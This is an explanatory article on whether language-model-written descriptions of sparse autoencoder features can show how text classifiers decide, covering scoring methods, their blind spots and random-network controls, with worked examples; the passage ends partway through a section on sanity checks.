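# Automated feature descriptions as evidence of how a classifier decides

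## From a feature description to a claim about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam or not spam, or loan approved or denied. The most accurate text classifiers are usually neural networks, whose internal numbers mean nothing to a reader. Feature descriptions are one attempt to make those numbers understandable. Researchers split them into thousands of separate signals, called features, and have a language model write a short description of what each feature responds to. They then use the descriptions of the strongest features to explain the classifier.

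*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. It presents its detectors, which separate machine-written peer reviews of scientific papers from human ones, as classifiers that operate on human-readable concepts. The paper lists twelve of the strongest features. One that pushes a review toward "machine" is described as "the word 'thorough'". Features that push toward "human" include the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence and the word "seem" in the statement of an opinion. A reader comes away believing that the detector is more likely to classify a review as human if the reviewer writes "I" and hedges, and less likely if the reviewer praises a thorough evaluation.

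*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) also picks out features that activate differently on two classes of examples, and interprets one of them as a feature for symbolic mathematics. But it explicitly does not claim that these features cause anything. The stronger, causal conclusion requires several further things to be true.

### Activations and polysemantic neurons

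A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers called activations, which it updates at each layer. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examines a news classifier with 768 activations per token at the layer chosen for analysis.

Reading the activations one neuron at a time sometimes works, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An observer who knows only that this neuron is active can infer very little about the text.

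The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons if each property gets its own direction in the space of activations, that is, its own mix of many neurons, and the directions overlap. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this overlap causes little interference as long as only a few of the properties are present at once.

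A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

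### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector into feature activations, and the decoder turns the feature activations back into an approximation of the vector:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

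for the encoder, and for the decoder

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector of one token, $n$ numbers long, and $m$ is the number of features, usually several times $n$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ (size $m \times n$) and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ determine what each feature detects. The function $\sigma$ is commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The number $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, also $n$ numbers long, is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset.

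Training adjusts the matrix, the directions and the offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy. Some designs drop the penalty and impose sparsity directly. For example, Kerrigan and colleagues keep the 8 largest of 6,144 feature activations on each token and set the others to zero.

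The loss has no term for human concepts or for the classifier's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training does not use a feature's downstream effects, so they can use those effects later as a check. Researchers hope that sparsity alone will yield features that each respond to one thing. Many features seem to do so, but a feature can be polysemantic, just as a neuron can.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that a text has or lacks and which they specify with a description in ordinary language. A feature counts as interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The description is therefore the only link between the number and the concept. A language model, the explainer, writes the description after reading passages that activate the feature,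 and researchers usually score it by how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from it. Cunningham and colleagues give some early examples, among them "legal terms and court case references" and a feature for the letter W.

### Reading a linear classifier

An SAE gives each feature an activation at every token, but a document classifier needs one number per feature, and researchers get that number in different ways. Dugan and colleagues take the highest activation in the document, so a single word can determine the feature's value. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sums the activations over all tokens and, in its preferred version, records only whether the total exceeds 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) usually takes just the last token's activations,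 by which point the network has processed everything before it.

Call the resulting number $a_i$. A linear classifier multiplies each $a_i$ by a weight $w_i$, which it learned from labelled examples, and adds everything to a constant $b$, the bias:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Feature $i$ contributes $c_i = w_i a_i$ to the score $s$ on this input. Logistic regression, the usual choice, converts the score into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score above zero means a probability above one half.

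An invented example is a classifier that separates sports news from business news. It has three features and a bias of −0.5, and a positive score means sports. Its input is an article on a football club's annual accounts.

| Description of the feature | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| statistics from a match | 1.2 | 2.0 | +2.4 |
| company profits and losses | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
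| names of Olympic events | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The score is −0.5 + 2.4 − 0.9 + 0 = 1.0, which gives a probability of about 0.73, so the classifier labels the article sports. If the match-statistics feature were zero, the score would be −1.4 and the probability about 0.20, so the label would be business. The feature with the largest weight contributes nothing because it never fires on this article. "Strongest feature" can therefore mean the one with the largest weight, the largest average contribution or the largest contribution on one input, and these rankings can differ.

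All of this arithmetic is exact, and replacing the three descriptions in the left-hand column with any others would not change any number in the table.

### Three set-ups that look alike on the page

The table above is from a classifier trained on features. Kantamneni and colleagues built many such classifiers across 113 two-class tasks. For each task, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the classes, typically 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression. Gallifant and colleagues did much the same for toxic text and harmful prompts, and the peer-review detectors are also classifiers of this type. The features are the classifier's only inputs, so their contributions and the bias account for the whole score.

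In other cases, the classifier comes first and an SAE is trained on its activations afterwards, so the classifier never took the SAE's features as inputs. Kerrigan and colleagues started from a finished network that sorts news into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They rank features by, for example, how many of the articles that activate a feature are assigned to Sports by the network, as a share of the total. Such a ranking shows which features correlate with which outputs.

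If the existing classifier is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation vector directly with weights $\mathbf{v}$, some of the arithmetic survives. Writing $\mathbf{x}$ as its reconstruction plus an error gives

$$s = b + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} = b + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

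Each feature again has a weight, $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. But the last term comes from whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and no description covers it. If a fine-tuned network has more layers after the features, its output generally can't be written as this kind of sum, so a researcher has to change a feature and rerun the later layers to learn its effect. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) test how much of a classifier's behaviour the reconstruction preserves by feeding it into the later layers in place of the original activations and counting how often the predicted class stays the same.

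In other cases there is no separate classifier, because a language model makes the decision itself. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used Google's Gemma-3 model to decide mortgage applications. They allowed it only two answer tokens, one for approval and one for denial, and the higher-scoring token was the decision. The model has 48 layers and no list of per-feature weights to consult.

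Reports easily confuse these set-ups. Dugan and colleagues, in one version of their system, fine-tune a neural detector, train SAEs on it, and then fit a new logistic regression to the features. The feature contributions they list are those of the new classifier, and may or may not also explain the neural detector, even where the two agree on every verdict. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, keep the steps separate. They first trained a probe to predict patients' race from the features of hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mention race, and found a feature connected with Black identity. But they wanted to know whether the language model relies on race when it judges, say, a patient's risk of becoming belligerent. The probe's weights cannot show this, so they raised the feature's activation inside the model and observed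 its answers.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the inference from a list of descriptions to a claim about a classifier runs as follows.

1. The description of each feature fits what the feature responds to.
2. The features shown represent the features that matter to the classifier.
3. The classifier's output depends on those features.
4. It depends on the concept named in the description, not on a cue beside it, meaning a surface trait such as a word or punctuation mark that tends to accompany the concept.

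Therefore the classifier decides by the concepts described.

Premise 1 concerns only text and activations, not the classifier, but whether it holds depends on the kind of text. For example, Ahsan and Wallace looked up a feature whose public description was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it fired on heart valve replacements.

Premise 2 is about how features are selected. Even an SAE with 6,144 features is too large for anyone to read through, so every report shows only a few, which someone chose by some rule. Ten features may account for most of a classifier's score or only a small part of it.

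Premise 3 is that the classifier relies on the feature, meaning that its output would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed fixed. Anyone can check this from the weights of a classifier trained on features, but the other two set-ups require an experiment.

Premise 4 can fail even when the other three hold. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature, which they describe as identifying mentions of living rooms, separated the English test sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase. The description fits the English text, and a probe built on this feature certainly depends on it, but the feature detects an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

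### What hangs on the conclusion

Some uses of feature descriptions don't need the full argument. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, such as one that biases a model's outputs. A researcher who treats a description as a lead to test loses little if it is wrong. An explanation of a decision about a person has to meet a higher standard. In February 2025, in a dispute over automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that whoever runs such a system must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, a legal news report, the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, and it may be appropriate to state how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

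Those are claims about what the classifier relies on. Suppose an editor rejects a peer review as machine-written, citing the word "thorough" as the reason, but the detector is responding to a layout that often comes with that word. The reviewer could delete the word, get the same verdict, and still not know what to contest.

An auditor who finds no mention of race in a mortgage model's feature descriptions can conclude that the model ignores race only if the descriptions are accurate and the list omits nothing that matters. Tripathy and Buckmann's experiments show how much a list can omit. Gemma-3 approved applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names at similar rates. But when the researchers amplified the difference between the two groups' internal activations and added it back at sensitive layers, almost all of the decisions reversed in one of the directions they tested.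 They could not trace that difference to any specific SAE features.

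## How descriptions are written and scored

Researchers used language models to describe neurons before using them to describe SAE features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then to grade the descriptions. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. According to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had scores of 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect.

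Researchers now use much the same procedure for SAE features, testing each description on passages the explainer did not read. A good score supports only premise 1, that the description fits the feature.

### Collecting passages and writing the description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure that is cheap enough to run on whole SAEs. They first ran a language model on 10 million tokens of general text and recorded when each feature fired. In an SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Such features get either no description or one based on little evidence, though they may well fire often on specialised text.

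For each remaining feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens that contain at least one activating token. They gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, these passages with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and instructed it to summarise the pattern briefly. It saw no passages where the feature is inactive, so it had no evidence that could show a description was too broad. They estimate that describing a million features this way costs about $200. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

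The description depends heavily on which 40 passages the explainer is given. Traditionally, these are the passages with the highest activations. For one feature, the explainer used those passages to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When given a sample from the feature's whole range of activations, it wrote a broader description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A second model then used each description to guess which passages activate the feature, and was right about 93% of the time with the broader description and 74% with the narrow one.

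Wide sampling can also produce poor descriptions. Another feature fires most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers. When the explainer was shown passages from the whole range of activations, it missed this and wrote a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored little better than chance. Still, Paulo and colleagues found that wide samples gave better scores on average. Descriptions based on top passages were better at ruling out passages where the feature does not fire, but they missed more of the weak activations.

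Gallifant and colleagues' preferred classifier set-up records only whether a feature's total activation in a document exceeds 1, so many weak activations can count as much as one strong one. A description written from the passages with the strongest activations may therefore not cover the text that pushes the total above 1.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation, and Feldhus and Kopf list ten other studies that do the same. The scorer, a language model, gets the description and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $p_t$, where $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are their averages:

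$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}$$

In an invented example, a feature described as "statistics from a match" fires only on the number in "scored 12 bonus points yesterday". The scorer reasonably guesses that the whole phrase about scoring activates it.

| | scored | 12 | bonus | points | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
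| True activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| True, minus its average of 2 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Predicted, minus its average of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Product of the last two rows | −2 | 8 | −2 | −2 | 8 |

The products add up to 10. The squared differences add up to 80 for the true activations and 20 for the predictions, so $r = 10/\sqrt{80 \times 20} = 0.25$. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

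Detection is an easier task. The scorer reads the description and several whole passages, and says whether each one activates the feature. The detection score is the share of correct answers. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Some of the markings are deliberately wrong. The fuzzing score is again the share of correct answers.

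On the invented passage, the scorer would probably pass both tests. It would identify the passage as containing match statistics, accept a marking on "12" and reject one on "yesterday". Yet the simulation score is only 0.25, because simulation also requires the scorer to predict that "scored" and "points" don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues found a real example, a feature for web addresses with query parameters. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could identify a web address but not the part of it that activates the feature.

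Another description had the opposite problem, which is worse for anyone explaining a classifier. It read "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a remark about formal tone, and scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer could identify whether a marked word was the right kind of verb, but such verbs are everywhere in English, and the description doesn't specify which passages contain the activating ones. If this feature were an input to a document classifier, its description would not help predict which documents the feature affects.

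Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70B costs about $680 by fuzzing and $590 by detection, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation and $18,700 for the token-by-token form.

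A description's score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Feldhus and Kopf add that the scorer is an opaque language model, so a high simulation score may reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns as well as the quality of the description.

### Precision, recall and the ten-passage test

A description can be wrong in two ways: it can cover text on which the feature stays silent, or leave out text on which the feature fires. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured the two errors separately. Let $D$ be the set of test cases that fit the description and $F$ the set on which the neuron or feature fires. Then

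$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap F|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap F|}{|F|}.$$

The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low.

In a classifier trained on features, a description with low precision leads a reader to expect a contribution to the score of a document that mentions the concept, but the feature contributes nothing. If recall is low, the feature adds to the score of documents unrelated to its description.

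Huang and colleagues give an example of how a poor description can get a perfect simulation score. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years appear equally often among the test cases for the description, the description has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

Bills and colleagues' simulation score used ten passages per neuron: five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", and the scorer correctly predicts activation there. The five random passages most likely contain neither year, and the scorer correctly predicts silence. The error can only show up if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share $n$ of all passages do, the probability of that is

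$$1 - (1-n)^5 \approx 5n.$$

If one passage in a thousand is of this kind, the test has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the wrong description gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. An even chance of including at least one "2001" would require about 700 random passages. It is far more efficient to list things that fit the description and check whether the neuron fires on each.

Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of descriptions for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 they counted with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found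 more than 95% of them valid.

The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 score 0.56. A neuron described as responding to the days of the week did not activate on a sentence beginning with "Thursday". Another, described as responding to the word "most" and to comparisons, did not activate on "the most talented artist". The correlation between the F1 score and the original GPT-4 simulation score was about −0.1, so among these neurons a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate description. However, all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so this correlation can't show that the score is worthless across its whole range.

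These results are now mainly of historical interest. They concern individual neurons, which are often polysemantic, in a model from 2019, and SAE features get clearly better scores than neurons in Paulo and colleagues' tests. The argument about random passages is not tied to that model, and it applies with more force to SAE features because they fire so rarely. (Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations to see whether the model's output followed, but that is a test of what a neuron does and not of what it responds to.)

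### Which measures penalise a description that is too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this kind of argument into a general check on scoring methods. They point out that nearly every method compares how strongly a unit fires on each input with whether the described concept is present in that input. The methods differ mainly in the formula used for the comparison and in the choice of inputs.

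Their introductory example has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only on the dogs and the cat. The description "animal" has a recall of 1, because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, but a precision of 0.5, because only half of the animals activate it. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, because it leaves out the cat. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. A very common check, in which people look at a feature's top passages and say whether the description fits them, therefore measures only recall, and both "animal" and "picture" would pass it.

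For the general check, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons and other units whose correct concepts were known, from both image and language models, and corrupted the concept labels in two ways. One test deleted a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should score the corrupted labels lower. The table shows how often several measures did so, counting only drops of more than 0.001.

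| Measure | Score fell when half the labels were missing | Score fell when the labels were doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Pearson correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Pearson correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 measures, and only five passed both tests: F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and two others that, like F1, combine precision and recall. They also tested a second version of Pearson correlation, which uses the same formula and fails only because half of its inputs are top activations, as in the original simulation score. They conclude that oversampling top activations makes correlation behave like recall, and they use this to explain Huang and colleagues' low F1 scores.

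The sampling also affected how consistently each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on neurons with known functions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation scored 0.88 with evenly sampled inputs and 0.66 with the top-and-random scheme.

The weakness shown in the row for balanced accuracy also affects detection. A detection score computed from equal numbers of activating and non-activating inputs is a balanced accuracy, because it averages the success rates on the two groups. Suppose the feature for "2000" is tested by detection on 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 90% chance that the test includes none of them. Even if it includes one, the score falls only from 1 to 0.995.

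### Close negatives

Non-activating passages should be chosen carefully. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so randomly chosen ones cover all sorts of topics, and almost any description on the right topic will separate them from the activating passages. They also can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, because they rarely contain the word. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests and suggest using passages that activate other features with similar directions.

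Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, applied a version of this idea by choosing negative sentences similar to those that activate the feature. For the feature that fires on "2000", these might be sentences about 1999 and 2001. With these harder tests, they found that existing methods tend to produce descriptions that are too broad and overlook polysemanticity. Their explainer also writes each description as separate components, so that one feature can have several meanings, and revises it over several rounds.

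Close negatives lower scores and make them harder to compare. A detection score of 0.75 against similar sentences may reflect a better description than a score of 0.9 against random ones.

### Features that miss text like their own examples

A description can also fail because the feature itself is inconsistent. If a feature fires on some requests for harmful advice and not on others, with no discernible pattern, no short description can have both high precision and high recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolated this problem by leaving descriptions out. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten new ones of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

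This method was applied to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, and most features did well. But of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on no more than a fifth.

The new passages that failed to activate a feature were mostly fair tests of it. Tian and colleagues had annotators compare 62 of these passages with the relevant feature's real examples, without knowing whether a passage had activated the feature. The annotators rated 79% of them "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the feature.

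The 6% probably doesn't apply to all features, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to yield 15 passages or that stopped firing when the passages were cut short. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, leaving the simpler and more common ones. When they added automated descriptions to the prompt, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. Based on samples, they attribute this to descriptions that were too general.

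### FADE's four measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replaced the single score with four, so that a bad result also indicates what is wrong.

- Clarity: a language model writes passages from the description alone. The score is high if these activate the feature much more strongly than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates whether the concept is present in real passages, drawn from different levels of activation. The score is high if passages with the concept have higher activations than passages without it.
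- Purity: this uses the same rated passages, ranked by activation. The score falls when passages without the concept appear near the top, as they do if the feature is polysemantic.
- Faithfulness: this is a causal measure of how far changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept.

One feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages that activated the feature contained the word "belt". Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts produces text about clothing. The description therefore had good recall but poor precision.

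In FADE, Puri and colleagues also examined simulation scores, using neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B written by a model that its developers had trained to do well on simulation. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness than the whole set, and worse on purity. Huang and colleagues had found much the same with an older model and a different test.

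The next table compares two sets of descriptions for features in two SAEs, one with 16,000 features and one with 65,000. One set of descriptions comes from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions that many researchers use. Puri and colleagues wrote the other set with improved prompts.

| Descriptions | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
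|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Improved prompts | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Improved prompts | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Better prompts improved the fit considerably, so a poor description doesn't prove that the feature is uninterpretable. Some descriptions in public libraries are probably much worse than they could be.

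The larger SAE did worse on every measure. Tian and colleagues likewise found that average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. But Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more features get higher scores. This may be because they used random negatives. A larger SAE tends to have more specific features, which are easy to tell apart from random text but harder to describe exactly. Puri and colleagues attribute their own result to this difficulty.

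### Descriptions from a feature's direction

All of these methods begin with passages that activate the feature, but Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, generate descriptions without them. They take a feature's direction, the vector it adds to the SAE's reconstruction, and add it to a language model's activations partway through the network while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation. They train the later layers to respond with the feature's description. The trained model can then describe features it wasn't trained on, and researchers don't have to run millions of tokens of text through the network first.

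The largest version uses Gemma 3 27B and was trained on 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia. Meng and colleagues had a language model judge whether the trained model's descriptions of new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. The descriptions agreed for 52.3% of a sample that met the same quality standard as the training descriptions, and for 56.1% of a sample that met a stricter one. On 200 features from the part of the SAE that the training prioritises, agreement was 80.5%. Before this training, the same model's descriptions agreed 1% to 3% of the time, so it had learned to read something from the directions.

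Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a description can agree with Neuronpedia's without being accurate. Neuronpedia's descriptions come from top-activating passages, with all the weaknesses of that method, and a model trained to reproduce them can learn their faults. Even in principle, a feature's direction may not show when the feature fires, because the encoder determines that, while the direction belongs to the decoder and determines what the feature adds. A description based on the direction still has to pass the same tests on text as any other.

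In some cases, though, the new description seems better. Neuronpedia's description of one feature is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's is "forever". In the feature's top passages, the token with the highest activation is always "forever". If a classifier used this feature, Neuronpedia's description would suggest that the classifier responds to the idea of permanence, but the top passages suggest that it responds to a single word.

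## Controls that test what a high score means

A high score supports a claim only if the score would probably have been lower had the claim been false. In terms of probability, a high score multiplies the odds of the claim by

$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Researchers estimate the denominator of this fraction with a control, in which they run the same procedure on a case where they know the claim is false. Suppose 80% of features from trained networks score above 0.8, and so do 76% of features from networks that have learned nothing. The ratio is then about 1.05, so a high score is almost no evidence that a network has learned anything.

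*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 control in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends the same kind of test for AI, in which researchers apply the whole method to a network with random weights and check whether it still returns an explanation. In one demonstration, a probe on the activations of a random network predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The network had not been trained, but its activations presumably still carried information about which words were in the review.

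Each control tests a particular claim. For example, comparison with a random network can test whether a high score is evidence that the network learned something, but not whether the scorer used the description.

### Features of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on random versions of the same models. One version was the model before training. They made two others by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and the other replaced them too. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them by fuzzing.

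The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model. So the result is strongest for large models, which people most want to explain.

A simple calculation shows how an SAE can find features in a random network. Suppose a token's embedding is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of properties, few of them present at once, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random layer that multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix $W$ gives

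$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

Only the directions of the properties have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this sparse structure and perhaps increase it, but they leave open whether this explains their results on Pythia.

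A harsher control gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so the network could not tell one word from another. The scores fell to near chance. Fuzzing therefore does not give every feature a high score, but a feature can score well by responding consistently to a single word.

Many features of the random networks seem to do that. One fires on "tasks", whether the text is about earning cryptocurrency or mitochondria. Its description mentions responsibilities and jobs, often in a professional context, which makes the feature sound more sophisticated than it is. Another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the explainer described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

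To measure how far features depend on single words, Heap and colleagues computed an entropy for each one:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $v$ in its top passages. A feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, about 2.1. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had good descriptions. The average scores didn't show this difference. Because of it, Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

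The description of a random network's feature can also be correct. If a feature fires on the word "tasks" and its description is "the word 'tasks'", premise 1 holds. Someone could train a linear classifier on such features, and it would rely on them as much as on any others. The control shows that a high score is not enough to infer that the network has learned a concept. This matters little for a description like "the word 'thorough'", but more for abstract ones. One feature of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model has a description about economic concepts, development and business, but in each of its three strongest examples it fires on "Development" in the phrase "Economic Development". If a classifier used this feature, a reader would need to know whether it also fires on "economic growth".

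### Autoencoders with random parts

Even if a network has learned meaningful features, an SAE might not find them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features, and checked how many of the true directions the SAEs recovered.

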